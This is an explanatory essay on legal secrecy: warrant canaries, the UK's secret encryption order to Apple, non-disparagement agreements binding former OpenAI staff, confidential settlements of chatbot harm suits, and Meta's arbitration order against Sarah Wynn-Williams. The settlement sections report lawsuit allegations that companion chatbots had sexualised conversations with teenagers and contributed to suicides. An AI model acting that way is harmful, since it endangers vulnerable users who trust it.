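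Either company might also dispute that section 2709 applies to it, since the section covers providers of communication services and a chatbot user is writing to a machine, not to another person. If the company was under a gag, much of that dispute would be secret. Even if the section does apply, the FBI can't use an NSL to obtain what people type into a chatbot, because that is content. To find out how often the American government reads those conversations, a reader would need the number of search warrants, which companies can publish exactly, and the number of surveillance court orders, which they can publish only in bands.

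## Warrant canaries and their use for employment contracts

A warrant canary is a regularly published statement that a company has received no secret demand, such as a national security letter with a gag order. The company may say this until such a demand arrives, and then it stops publishing the statement. Readers who notice can guess why, even though the gag order forbids the company from telling them. The name refers to the canaries that miners took underground because carbon monoxide made the birds ill before it affected people.

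In 2024, people worried about OpenAI's exit papers borrowed the idea for employment contracts, where it has to work rather differently.

### How the statement works

The idea dates from 2002, when a member of an internet mailing list suggested it for internet providers, and some American public libraries used it in response to the Patriot Act. *What is a warrant canary?*, a 2014 guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, reproduces eleven examples. One is a sign that reads "THE FBI HAS NOT BEEN HERE" and advises readers to watch for its removal.

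A canary needs a date, because otherwise readers can't tell a current page from one last updated three years ago. The storage company rsync.net, which began publishing its canary in 2006, also quotes a recent news headline to prove that it did not write the statement in advance. It adds a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, so that someone who took over the website could not forge the next statement. SpiderOak, another storage company, required three people in different places to sign its six-monthly "All Clear!" message.

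How much a reader can learn from a canary depends on its wording. A company that says it has "never" received a secret order can signal one by removing the statement, but only once. A statement that it received none in the past six months can disappear and later return. A canary can also name a single type of order, which tells readers more than the official reporting bands, since those start at zero and can combine several types.

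### Whether a government can compel a lie

The legal theory behind canaries is that an American government body can forbid speech more easily than it can force somebody to say something false. The First Amendment limits compelled speech as well as censorship. Courts have held that New Hampshire could not make drivers display the motto "Live Free or Die" on their number plates. They have sometimes upheld compulsory statements, such as health warnings on cigarettes, but EFF notes that these cases tend to depend on the statement being true. On this theory, the FBI can order a company to keep quiet about a letter but can't make it keep saying that it hasn't received one.

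Wexler (2014), in *Warrant Canaries and Disclosure by Design*, argued that courts should apply strict scrutiny to an order forcing a company to publish a false canary. The government would have trouble showing that it needed to force a false statement, because it already lets companies report the number of secret orders in bands and could offer a canary's publisher the same option. The government might reply that a company with nothing to report doesn't need a band, so switching to one would reveal that it had received its first order. Wexler accepted that this reply had some force, but thought the government would still find a forced lie harder to defend than a gag.

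Her argument assumes that the company can lawfully stop publishing. A judge might treat removing the canary as a disclosure, because the company had already told readers what its removal would mean. Moxie Marlinspike, a security researcher, wrote in 2014 that every lawyer he had spoken to expected removing a canary to have the same legal consequences as announcing the order outright. EFF considers canaries lawful, but it advises a company that receives a demand it is barred from disclosing to go to court before its next statement is due. It also suggests leaving a few months between the end of each reporting period and the report, so a judge has time to rule.

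Courts have barely tested warrant canaries. EFF knew of no decision upholding one in 2014, and in 2015 it wrote that no court had addressed whether a company must reissue a statement that has become false. No published decision appears to have settled the question since. Twitter's lawsuit came closest, but the final ruling was about publishing exact figures, not about whether a company can be forced to lie. A court could also have decided the question in a sealed case whose outcome the company could not disclose.

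The theory behind warrant canaries fails for some Australian warrants because Parliament also made it illegal to say truthfully that no warrant has been received. A 1995 law on intercepting communications forbids people to disclose the "existence or non-existence" of certain warrants, and a 2015 law applies the same rule to warrants for journalists' phone and internet records. A company therefore can't legally start a canary about these warrants, even if it has never received one. Open University's *Resisting Access Requests* accordingly advises organisations to take legal advice before publishing a canary. A similar American law would be much harder to reconcile with the First Amendment than a gag on companies that have dealt with the FBI, because it would also silence companies that haven't.

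### What happened when canaries disappeared

In November 2013 Apple said it had never received an order under section 215 of the Patriot Act, which the government had used to collect Americans' call records in bulk. In September 2014 the news site Gigaom noticed that this statement was missing from Apple's two latest reports. Nobody seems to have noticed the omission when the first of the two came out. Gigaom's discovery drew attention, but Wexler thought it was probably a false alarm caused by a change in the reports' format. Her explanation is plausible because in January 2014 the government had begun letting companies report the combined number of all their national security orders as a range, and a separate statement about section 215 would not fit well with that format.

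Reddit said in its report for 2014 that it had never received a national security letter or any other classified request for user information. The next report, published in March 2016, omitted that statement. Reddit's chief executive told users that he had been advised not to say anything either way. His reply was about as strong a hint of a secret order as a gagged executive could give, but Reddit does not appear to have confirmed one since.

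The clearest case is Riseup, a volunteer-run group in Seattle that provides email to activists. Its canary lapsed in November 2016, and the group did not answer requests to update it. In February 2017 Riseup confirmed that it had received two sealed FBI warrants. One concerned a contact address for an extortion ring that threatened to knock websites offline, and the other concerned an account used to extort money with ransomware. Users who suspected a gag order were right, but for three months they could not tell whether the FBI wanted criminals' accounts or activists' email. Riseup has since restored the page but left out the promise that it is under no gag order.

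Two other lapses came with an explanation. Silent Circle, which sold encrypted phones, called the removal of its canary in 2016 a "business decision". In 2024 the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum cryptocurrency, deleted its canary and stated publicly that a state authority had made a voluntary enquiry and required confidentiality. Of these five cases, only Riseup's is confirmed to have involved a secret demand. The five are well-known cases rather than a random sample, and they exclude any lapse that nobody noticed.

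Lapses were also hard to track. In 2015, EFF and several partners set up a website called Canary Watch to monitor warrant canaries, but they stopped monitoring in May 2016. EFF later described canaries posted in website banners and on a site for programmers. Some were updated daily, others once a year, and some never after the first posting. Software could not reliably follow so many formats. EFF still considered the project a success because it had drawn attention to secret orders.

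### Britain's secret order to Apple

Wexler also predicted in 2014 that a product could work as a canary. If a company advertised security that even it could not break and then withdrew the claim, customers might infer that it had received a secret order. Her examples included the iPhone. She also pointed to Lavabit, a secure email service whose founder shut it down after receiving secret orders for customer data. He wrote that the law prevented him from explaining the shutdown, and journalists quickly worked out roughly why it had happened.

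Apple customers in Britain were in much the same position in February 2025. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the British government can give a company a technical capability notice, which can require the company to change its service so that the authorities can obtain data. On 7 February the Washington Post reported that Apple had received one in January. The notice apparently targeted Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the encryption keys for backups, photos and notes on the user's devices, where Apple can't reach them. The newspaper predicted that Apple would stop offering the setting in Britain rather than weaken it.

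Apple stopped offering the setting to new British users later that month. In a public statement, it said it was "deeply disappointed" that it could no longer offer the setting and that it had never built a back door into any product, but it gave no reason for the change. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, pointed out that if the government's notice was the reason, Apple would be forbidden to say so.

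The withdrawal alone would have been ambiguous, like the missing sentence in Apple's 2014 report. The leak was only an anonymous claim until Apple did what the article had predicted, and the two together were hard to explain without a secret order. But sending this signal meant that British customers lost the protection, and the signal reached only them. A later court filing indicated that the order covered iCloud users worldwide, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*, yet customers elsewhere kept the setting and saw no change.

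Apple challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The government asked the tribunal to leave the March 2025 hearing off its public list, to keep even the existence of the case secret. Singh and Johnson (2025), in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, refused, calling an entirely secret hearing "a truly extraordinary step". They listed the hearing without the parties' names, and in April they made the names and the subject of the case public. The government lost even though judges normally have to accept a minister's view of a security risk unless it is irrational.

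The order remained officially unconfirmed. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the head of American intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand, but in October the Financial Times reported that the government had issued a new one. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim after what it called a change of circumstances, and Apple brought another in July 2026. In ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the information regulator ruled that the Home Office could respond to a freedom-of-information request by refusing to confirm or deny that it held anything on the subject.

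On 19 November 2026 the tribunal ruled that the British government could not keep its encryption order to Apple secret. The judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), included the one who had tried to end the Afghan super-injunction. They quoted a letter from two members of the US Congress, who wrote that the British government had let Apple brief the American vice-president and attorney general but had forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* that the judges concluded that ministers, senior officials or political advisers had authorised press briefings confirming the order while the Home Office publicly refused to confirm it. The judges wrote that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about the order, and that anyone could get the answer from Google's chatbot.

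Martin (2026) reported in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that within hours the government was defending "this Technical Capability Notice" by name. The tribunal did not publish the order's contents and has not decided whether the order is lawful, a question it expects to hear in the first half of 2027. Confirmation took more than 21 months from the leak, and it came partly because the government had talked too much. The government might well have won if it had kept strictly to its policy of silence.

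### The list of former OpenAI staff

A warrant canary has to be published before a gag takes effect, and hardly anyone publishes a statement about their contracts before leaving a job. After news of OpenAI's agreements came out, some users of the forum LessWrong began posting dated notices that they had signed no agreement they were forbidden to mention, and one promised to update his at least once a year. Such notices may expose future agreements, but they came too late for people who had already signed OpenAI's.

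The canaries post of May 2024 listed former OpenAI staff, estimated that more than 500 might have signed the exit agreement, and invited anyone who was not bound by it to say so. Such a public statement is a non-disparagement canary. It relies on people who are not bound speaking up, whereas a warrant canary relies on a gagged company falling silent. Someone who is still bound breaks no promise by doing nothing, but her silence becomes more noticeable as her former colleagues declare themselves free.

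Five people had publicly reported being released from the agreement, and a few others had said that they had refused to sign it or had never been offered it. The post's greatest concern was where some of the rest now worked. An early version counted at least 12 people in AI policy and six in safety evaluation. They included the head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, the chief technology officer of its British counterpart and the head of governance at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Appearing on the list meant only that a person had worked at OpenAI and might have signed.

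Three of the people named, who held leading policy and evaluation jobs, soon replied that they had never signed. The METR employee said that OpenAI had recently released them from the agreement. The authors removed all four names. The method had worked as intended for these people, but the corrections suggest that the figure of 500 included a fair number who had never been bound.

Jacob Hilton, the former OpenAI researcher who had disputed the authors' reading of the contract, doubted that the agreement much affected the work of officials and evaluators. He argued that they usually avoid disparaging AI companies anyway because they don't want to seem partisan. He also said that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and had been under the agreement until recently. Others in the discussion replied that the promise not to disparage matters most on the rare occasion when an official does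 have to criticise a company. One gave the example of an evaluator whose published results make OpenAI look especially bad next to its competitors, and who might reasonably fear that the results count as disparagement.

Hilton is probably right that few evaluations would have broken the clause, which covered only statements calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. But his critics have the better argument about secrecy. An official who had promised not to criticise the company could not disclose that promise without breaking the agreement, so readers could not allow for the conflict of interest as they can when an official declares OpenAI shares.

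### What a person's silence shows

A reader can infer more from the silence of someone on such a list when more of the free people say they are free. Suppose 100 people have left a company, 60 of them are bound, and no bound person claims to be free. If 10 per cent of the 40 free people say so, four speak and 96 stay silent. The chance that a silent person is bound is then 60/96, or 0.625, barely higher than the 0.6 before anyone spoke. If 80 per cent of the free people speak, only 68 people are silent and the chance rises to 60/68, or 0.88.

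In general, if *b* is the share of people who are bound and *s* is the share of free people who say so, the chance that a silent person is bound is *b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *s*)). With 60 per cent bound, about 92 per cent of the free people would have to speak before a reader could be 95 per cent sure about a silent one. The result also depends heavily on how many people are bound to begin with:

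| Bound, out of 100 | Free people who say so | Silent people | Chance that a silent person is bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10% | 96 | 0.625 |
| 60 | 80% | 68 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 10% | 91 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 80% | 28 | 0.36 |

By June 2024 the OpenAI case probably looked more like the third row than the first. Kelsey Piper, the journalist who had exposed the exit papers, wrote under the post that she was "quite confident" OpenAI had withdrawn the agreement widely. She had spoken to about half a dozen former employees before the releases began, and all of them later told her they had been released. They had nothing obvious in common that would have led OpenAI to release only them. People who had signed before 2019 did not always get an email, but those she knew of were released when they asked.

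One of the post's authors objected that people who were still bound could not say so. They could not say so publicly, but Piper also took anonymous messages, and nobody had told her they had been left out. This makes her evidence better than the list's. If OpenAI had released nearly everyone, five public statements among 500 people would put *s* at around 1 per cent, and at that level silence hardly changes the estimate.

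The exception was people with mutual agreements, whom OpenAI had said it would not release. Piper said that these included Ilya Sutskever and probably the leaders of Anthropic who had come from OpenAI. OpenAI's announcement gave readers good reason to suspect that these people were still bound, and their silence added little evidence.

### Forced denials and other reasons for silence

The calculation assumes that nobody who is bound claims to be free. The First Amendment gives some support to that assumption when a government imposes the gag, but it does not restrain a private company. A commenter under the post pointed out that contracts can require speech, and that nothing obvious stops a future exit agreement from requiring signatories to deny that it exists. If everyone obeyed such a clause, the 60 bound people in the second row of the table would join the 32 free people who say they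 are free. About 65 per cent of the declarations would then be false, and only eight people, all of them free, would stay silent.

No known exit agreement requires signatories to lie. One commenter found it hard to imagine OpenAI suing someone for failing to lie, or getting far if it did, and a court might well refuse to enforce the requirement. Putting it in writing would also be a large risk for a company, since anyone who refused to sign, as Daniel Kokotajlo did, could show it to a journalist. A subtler term might forbid new signatories to change any public statement about their contracts. This would threaten the LessWrong notices and look much less outrageous.

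A more serious problem, because it already happens, is that people who are free to speak are reluctant to do so. Hilton thought that some released staff still worried about legal ambiguities or retaliation, while others were taking time to decide what to say. Many didn't want to be associated with a controversy, or didn't want to criticise their former employer and so saw no reason to announce that they could. Others had a release that did not cover the secrecy clause and thought they still couldn't mention it.

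The post acknowledged that ordinary staff might stay quiet, but called silence surprising from people who worked on policy or evaluation, since a continuing ban on criticism would be close to disqualifying for them. Applying the calculation to this group is sensible because *s* should be higher among people with a strong reason to answer. But if Hilton is right that officials avoid commenting on companies at all, *s* may be no higher for them than for anyone else. One participant suggested that people taking up independent leadership roles should state clearly that they have no conflicts of interest, including legal obligations. If everyone in such a role had to answer, there would no longer be an innocent explanation for silence.

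Even a perfect list would cover only the non-disparagement clause. Ordinary confidentiality duties and informal pressure, which the METR employee thought mattered more than the clause, would remain. The employee added that many researchers want to be seen as neutral experts, not campaigners. Someone can truthfully declare that she is under no non-disparagement clause and still be unable to reveal the test results that worry her. Readers would therefore be wrong to take her declaration to mean that she has nothing bad to report.

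The METR employee preferred an idea that Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher, had published in 2018. A company would mark certain public claims as "underlined statements", and its employees could anonymously attach public caveats or contradictions. For example, it might underline a promise to pause development at a given level of danger until it had certain safeguards in place. Outsiders would then learn what employees think is wrong, which they can't learn from a canary. But the company would have to agree to the system, and employees on a safety team of twenty people would not have much anonymity.

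## Confidential settlements

People who say an AI product harmed them can also be bound by a secrecy clause, because companies that settle such claims often want silence in return. In January 2026 the chatbot company Character.AI and Google agreed to settle five lawsuits over harm to children and teenagers, two of whom had died by suicide. The terms are secret, including anything the families promised not to say, but outsiders know much about the accusations because the families sued before they settled.

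### What a settlement can hide

The settlement amount is the simplest thing to hide, and most laws against secret settlements allow parties to hide it. The evidence usually matters more to outsiders. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand the other's internal documents before trial, a process called discovery, and judges often limit who may see them. If the case settles first, the lawyers typically return or destroy their copies, and no executive has to explain the documents in open court. Most settlements also state that the defendant admits nothing. Outsiders can't tell whether a company paid because it knew it was at fault or because a trial would have cost more.

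The existence of a settlement is much harder to hide once somebody has sued. A lawsuit has a docket, the court's numbered list of everything filed in the case. It shows who sued whom, what the complaint alleged, how the judge ruled and when the case ended. A sealed document normally still has an entry, so a reader can see that it was withheld. The parties need only file a short notice of dismissal to end an ordinary case. If the notice says "with prejudice", the plaintiff can't bring the claim again, and a reader can often guess that the defendant paid her.

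Researchers at the Federal Judicial Center, which studies the American federal courts, looked for sealed settlement agreements in nearly 289,000 civil cases. They reported in 2004 that fewer than one case in 200 had one. Secret settlements may still be common, because parties can keep an agreement out of the court file and so seldom need a judge to seal it.

### The Clifford agreement

In October 2016, less than two weeks before the American presidential election, Donald Trump's lawyer Michael Cohen paid $130,000 to Stephanie Clifford, an adult-film actress who performs as Stormy Daniels. In return she promised not to talk about a sexual encounter that she says she had with Trump in 2006, and which he denies. She hadn't sued anyone, so there was no docket for a journalist to find.

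The contract called Stormy Daniels "Peggy Peterson" and Donald Trump "David Dennison." A separate side letter matched the false names to the real people, so anyone who found only the main contract would not have known whom it concerned. Michael Cohen sent the money through a company he had just set up, which kept Trump's name off the transfer. The contract also sent disputes to private arbitration, where they would leave no public record.

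Clifford would owe $1 million each time she broke her promise, nearly eight times what she had received. Such a sum, called liquidated damages, is supposed to be a reasonable estimate of the loss, and a court can refuse to enforce it if it is really a punishment. But Clifford would have had to break the agreement, or sue, to find out whether a court would enforce the sum.

The secret lasted more than fourteen months, until the Wall Street Journal reported the payment in January 2018. Statements denying the affair then appeared over Clifford's signature. She later said on television that the denial was false and that she had felt she had no choice but to sign it. A signatory under pressure may therefore lie even if no contract requires it, which is a further weakness of non-disparagement canaries. At the end of January the talk-show host Jimmy Kimmel asked her whether she had an NDA, and she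 avoided the question. When he observed that someone without one could say so, she told him he was smart.

Cohen admitted in February that he had made the payment. In March Clifford sued to have the contract declared invalid, arguing that Trump had never signed it, and attached a copy to her complaint. This put the pseudonyms and the $1 million clause on a public docket for the first time. Cohen's company responded that she might already owe at least $20 million, but that September the company and Trump stopped trying to enforce the agreement. A federal judge dismissed her case because there was nothing left to decide, so no court ruled on whether the secrecy terms were valid. In 2024 a New York jury convicted Trump of falsifying business records to disguise his repayments to Cohen, a verdict he has appealed.

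### Why a defendant pays extra for silence

The economists Andrew Daughety and Jennifer Reinganum built a series of models of secret settlement, starting with *Hush Money* (1999). In these models, a defendant has injured more than one person, and one victim sues before the others. Publicity about her case may alert victims who didn't know what had caused their injuries, and the outcome can help them judge how strong their own claims are. Secrecy weakens both effects, so the first plaintiff can charge the defendant for her silence even though she has no stake in the later claims.

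Suppose a product has injured two people, each with a claim that would settle for $1 million. There is a 60 per cent chance that the second victim will claim if the first settlement is public, but only a 10 per cent chance if it is secret. Secrecy saves the company an expected $500,000, so it will pay the first plaintiff up to that much extra for her silence. If they split the saving equally, she gets $1.25 million instead of $1 million, and the company keeps the other $250,000. Their gain comes entirely from the second victim, whose expected compensation falls from $600,000 to $100,000.

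Secrecy lowers the company's total expected bill from $1.6 million to $1.35 million. A design change costing $1.5 million that prevented both injuries would therefore have saved the company money if settlements were public, but not if they were secret. Daughety and Reinganum reached this conclusion more generally in *Secrecy and Safety* (2005). In their model, a firm that settles secretly sells products that are less safe on average than those of a firm committed to openness.

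Customers who realise this will buy less from the secretive firm. The open firm pays more in compensation and safety research but keeps its customers, so it may prefer openness if it can prove cheaply enough, for example through an audit, that it has no secret settlements. This part of the model fits chatbots poorly, because a teenager choosing a free chatbot is unlikely to wonder whether its maker has been settling lawsuits, and a parent who does wonder has no audit to consult.

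### The settlements with Character.AI and Google

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google in a Florida federal court in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after months of conversations with a chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the case continue, declining at that early stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech (Levine, 2026, *Character.AI & Google Move to Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*). Garcia's complaint and the judge's ruling are still public.

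Court dockets also revealed the settlements. Mealey's *Parties Seek Stay After Possible Settlement Of AI Chatbot Suit* (2026) reports that on 6 January 2026 the parties to a Texas case asked the court to pause it and announced a settlement that would probably resolve similar cases too. A filing in Garcia's case the next day showed that she had settled with Google, Character.AI and both founders. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports four more settled cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), Conway dismissed Garcia's suit but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or show good cause to reopen the case.

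Fortune (2026) noted that the filings contained no admission of liability. The companies also did not disclose how much they would pay, how they would divide the cost, or whether the families had accepted a ban on criticism. Some of the secrecy protects children. Law360's *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* (2025), a docket listing for one of the settled suits, identifies the plaintiff only by initials.

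Because there was no trial, no jury decided whether the chatbot was a defective product, and no executive had to testify about what the companies knew of the risk to children. The public also lost the chance of an appeal ruling on whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output. A commentary from the think tank AEI says chatbot suits in general raise critical questions that settlements won't resolve.

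About a week after the settlements became public, Character.AI and the Social Media Victims Law Center, which represented the families, issued a joint statement. It said the families would continue their advocacy on AI safety, so the settlements evidently did not silence them completely. According to Legal Newsline, the statement also credited Character.AI with "innovative and decisive steps" on teenagers' safety, although the law firm had accused the company of failing to protect children. The firm may have meant the praise, since Character.AI had by then barred under-18s from open-ended chats, but outsiders cannot tell whether the deal required it.

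The cases also became harder to follow. The law firm said it had settled every claim it had brought against the company over harm to children. One of those claims was apparently a Colorado suit over the death of 13-year-old Juliana Peralta, which Levine still described in June as part of the growing litigation.

By January 2026 the press had covered Garcia's case for more than a year, so secrecy could do little to keep other families from learning of the danger, but it could still hide what a claim was worth and what the internal documents showed. Google gained the same advantage in June, when it confidentially settled a suit over harm from YouTube a month before a Los Angeles trial (Patton, 2026, *YouTube Settles Bellwether Social Media Harm Suit Ahead of California Trial*). The suit was a bellwether, a test case whose verdict helps both sides value the remaining claims, so the other plaintiffs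 have to negotiate without that verdict.

A private settlement doesn't bind the states. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026 and Pennsylvania in May, and state lawyers can demand internal documents in their own cases.

Character.AI's bankruptcy might also reveal settlement sums. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). A bankrupt American company has to list its assets, debts and recent payments. Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) directs readers to a public website with the court documents. If the company still owed the families money, they would be creditors, and the sums could appear in those documents.

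Character.AI's bankruptcy filings may well not reveal the settlement amounts. As of mid-October, the company had yet to file its lists of assets and debts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The list of payments to ordinary creditors normally goes back only 90 days, in this case to mid-July, and the company could have paid the families before then. Google or an insurer could have paid instead, and a judge can keep sensitive details out of public view. KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* (2026) reports that the initial filing put total liabilities between $50 million and $100 million. That range is far too broad to reveal any one settlement.

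### The suits against OpenAI

None of the families suing OpenAI is publicly known to have settled. A San Francisco court is handling their suits together as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the motion that led to this. The motion described eight of the suits, five of them over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. In October the plaintiffs' lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, including one over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib, and expected them to join the rest.

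Coordinating the cases makes one family's silence less valuable to OpenAI. Lawyers in coordinated cases can usually share evidence, so if one family settled, the others would still have access to OpenAI's documents. If OpenAI settled with every plaintiff at once, nobody who had seen the documents would have a reason to present them at trial, and new plaintiffs would have to request them again.

The dockets omit any family that settled with an AI developer before suing. Such an agreement would be as hard to find as Clifford's was before January 2018, and nobody outside the companies can say whether any exist.

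### Legal limits on secret settlements

California restricts secrecy mainly in cases about sexual offences and mistreatment at work. Section 1002 of its Code of Civil Procedure prohibits settlement terms that hide the facts of a civil case about childhood sexual abuse or certain other serious sexual offences. A lawyer who demands such a term can face professional discipline. Section 1001 has applied a similar rule to other sexual assault and harassment claims since 2019. Since 2022 it has also applied to all workplace harassment, discrimination and retaliation covered by the state's civil-rights law. Both sections let the parties keep the settlement amount secret. Section 1001 also lets claimants ask to keep their identities hidden, unless a government body or public official is on the other side.

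Section 1001 protects only facts related to a claim that somebody has filed with a court or an agency, so a defendant can avoid it by paying before the claim is filed. It would not have applied to the Clifford agreement, because Clifford had filed no claim and, by her own account, the encounter was consensual. It also does not cover a death that a family blames on a chatbot. Garcia's suit alleged that the chatbot had sexualised conversations with her son, but a family would struggle to show that messages written by software amount to an offence listed in section 1002. A California bill in 2022 would have restricted secrecy about defective products, but it failed.

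The federal Speak Out Act of 2022 stops courts from enforcing an NDA or non-disparagement clause in a sexual assault or sexual harassment dispute if the person agreed to the clause "before the dispute arises". A contract that an employee signs on her first day therefore can't keep her from describing harassment that happens later. The Act doesn't apply to settlements, because people sign them after the dispute has begun. The distinction makes sense, because someone settling a claim knows what she is agreeing not to talk about. A new researcher who promises never to criticise an AI company doesn't know this, but the Act doesn't protect her criticism about safety because it covers only sexual assault and harassment.

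Sunshine-in-litigation laws, which limit secrecy about public dangers, are the closest fit for the chatbot cases. Florida's law, passed in 1990, voids any part of a contract that conceals a public hazard, including a product that has caused injury and is likely to cause more. Journalists can challenge such terms themselves, so a reporter could try to challenge Garcia's settlement if Florida law governs it. Character.AI would reply that further injury is unlikely because it has since barred children from open-ended chats. The reporter would also have to argue, without having read the agreement, that it conceals a hazard.

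A Texas court rule goes further in one respect, because it presumes that even an unfiled settlement is an open court record, apart from the amount, if the agreement restricts information about a probable danger to public health or safety. This gives outsiders a right to ask for agreements that the parties never showed a judge. But the rule applies to state courts, and the Texas suit against Character.AI was in federal court. Members of Congress have proposed federal sunshine laws since the 1990s, but none has passed. Without a specific statute, anyone challenging a secrecy term has to persuade a judge that the public interest outweighs the parties' agreement.

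### Claimants who want secrecy

Some claimants want secrecy at least as much as the defendant does. The evidence in a chatbot case includes a child's most private conversations, and a family may not want classmates or strangers to read them. A family that has received a large payment may want to hide it from fraudsters. A ban on secrecy would also stop the first victim from selling her silence. In the example above, she would lose $250,000 that she may badly need, for the benefit of someone she has never met.

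Defendants can also reasonably argue that settling a weak claim to avoid the cost of a trial may attract more weak claims if the amount becomes public. The legal scholar Arthur Miller argued in 1991 that courts exist mainly to resolve disputes, not to inform the public. His argument is less persuasive for a new kind of product, because regulators may know little about it until somebody sues. Garcia's suit, for example, did much to bring the danger of companion chatbots to public attention.

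The compromise in Section 1001 would also work for product cases. A family could keep its name and the amount private but could still describe what the product did. The company would give up only the secrecy that harms later victims, though it might then offer the first family less money.

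## Arbitration and the order against Sarah Wynn-Williams

The families who settled with Character.AI had gone to court first, so their accusations are still on a public docket. Arbitration usually leaves no docket. The parties appoint a private person to decide the dispute, and courts normally enforce the decision.

Since March 2025, an arbitrator's order has stopped Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, from promoting her memoir or criticising the company, now called Meta. The public knows about the order because Meta published it.

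### How arbitration hides a dispute

People usually agree to arbitration long before a dispute arises, by signing the papers for a new job or accepting the terms when they open an account. In September 2025 a mother told a US Senate hearing that Character.AI had tried to push her family's case into arbitration because her son had accepted its terms at 15.

The claimant files a demand for arbitration with a private provider, such as the American Arbitration Association (AAA). The provider keeps no public docket, the hearing is private, and the arbitrator's decision, called an award, goes only to the two sides. A journalist who wants to know what former employees have accused a company of therefore has no public complaint to read.

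The AAA's rules require its staff and arbitrators to keep a case confidential but leave the parties free to talk about it. A claimant has to stay silent only if her contract or the arbitrator requires it. If the contract makes even the existence of the case confidential, the restriction conceals itself. Awards become public mainly when one side asks a court to enforce or cancel them, and a company that loses can avoid enforcement proceedings by paying the award. The AAA has long sold copies of employment awards, but it normally removes the names.

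The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 requires American courts to enforce written arbitration agreements unless there is a reason that would undo any contract, such as fraud or duress. States therefore can't ban these agreements simply because they distrust arbitration. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that would have stopped employers from making arbitration a condition of a job. A judge can cancel an arbitrator's award only on narrow grounds, such as corruption or the arbitrator exceeding their powers, and an ordinary legal mistake is not enough.

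### The severance agreement

Wynn-Williams joined Facebook in 2011 and became its director of global public policy. The company fired her on 24 August 2017, and she signed a severance agreement two weeks later. The timing matters to her lawsuit, but the journalist Carole Cadwalladr mistakenly calls it a joining agreement, and Wilkins (2026), in *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets*, also wrongly says she signed it when she was hired.

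Wynn-Williams's *Complaint* (2026), which opened her lawsuit against Meta, quotes the agreement's main terms. She agreed not to make "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about the company, its staff, its products or her departure. The word "critical" covers even mild, accurate criticism, whereas OpenAI's clause covered only statements calculated to harm its reputation. She could still offer good-faith opinions in later jobs, so long as they were not disparaging. Meta promised not to disparage her either, and both sides agreed to arbitrate any dispute about the agreement. None of the terms she quotes forbids her to mention the agreement.

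Wynn-Williams argues she signed under duress. She says she had paid more than $300,000 of company travel costs with her own money, including luxury hotel rooms for Mark Zuckerberg, and could claim it back only if she signed. She says she also needed the company's health insurance for herself and her two young children, as she was still ill from complications of childbirth. She alleges that her manager, Joel Kaplan, had sexually harassed her and that Facebook dismissed her while she was gathering evidence. Kaplan denies harassing her, and Meta says an internal investigation cleared him. A Meta spokesman has said the company fired her for "poor performance and toxic behavior".

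Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* reports Meta's argument that Wynn-Williams agreed to arbitrate when she accepted a $780,000 payout. A large payment doesn't rule out duress, but it will make duress harder to prove.

### The emergency order

Macmillan planned to publish the memoir, *Careless People*, in the United States on 11 March 2025. Four days earlier, Meta filed for arbitration and asked for an emergency order against Wynn-Williams and her publishers. It wanted to stop the book altogether. An emergency arbitrator from the AAA, Nicholas Gowen, heard the request on publication day and ruled the next day.

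Wynn-Williams didn't attend the hearing. She alleges that Meta sent notice of it only to a defunct email address from its old records. After Meta won, it emailed the order to an address she did use and sent someone to hand it to her at home in London.

Gowen could not stop publication, because Macmillan and its imprint had not signed the severance agreement. The book went on sale and reached number one on the *New York Times* bestseller list.

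The order barred Wynn-Williams from making the kinds of comment listed in the severance agreement, promoting the book or repeating her earlier criticism. It also required her to retract that criticism where she could. These terms applied "regardless of whether Ms. Wynn-Williams believes her statements are true or false".

Gowen made two findings that are typical of temporary orders. He found that Meta would suffer "immediate and irreparable loss" without the order (Insurance Journal, 2025), and that it had shown "a likelihood of success on the merits" (quoted by KQED). The second finding is a prediction of who will win the full case. He made it after hearing only one side, and because it concerned a contract, he did not need to decide whether anything in the book was false.

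Meta put the order on its website the same day. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, posted it with a statement that the ruling "affirms" that the "false and defamatory book should never have been published", according to Fortune (2025). The ruling did not affirm this, and Meta had not brought a defamation claim, in which the truth of the book would have been a defence. In June 2026 the company told the Associated Press that an arbitrator had "already ruled" that the book broke the agreement, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *‘Careless People’ author claims Meta surveilled her for a year*. That statement is closer to what happened, but it still presents the arbitrator's prediction as a final decision.

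The arbitration was private, which made this easier. In a court case, reporters could have read both sides' papers and attended the hearing. Here they saw only the one document that Meta, which had won, chose to release, and Wynn-Williams was no longer allowed to criticise the company.

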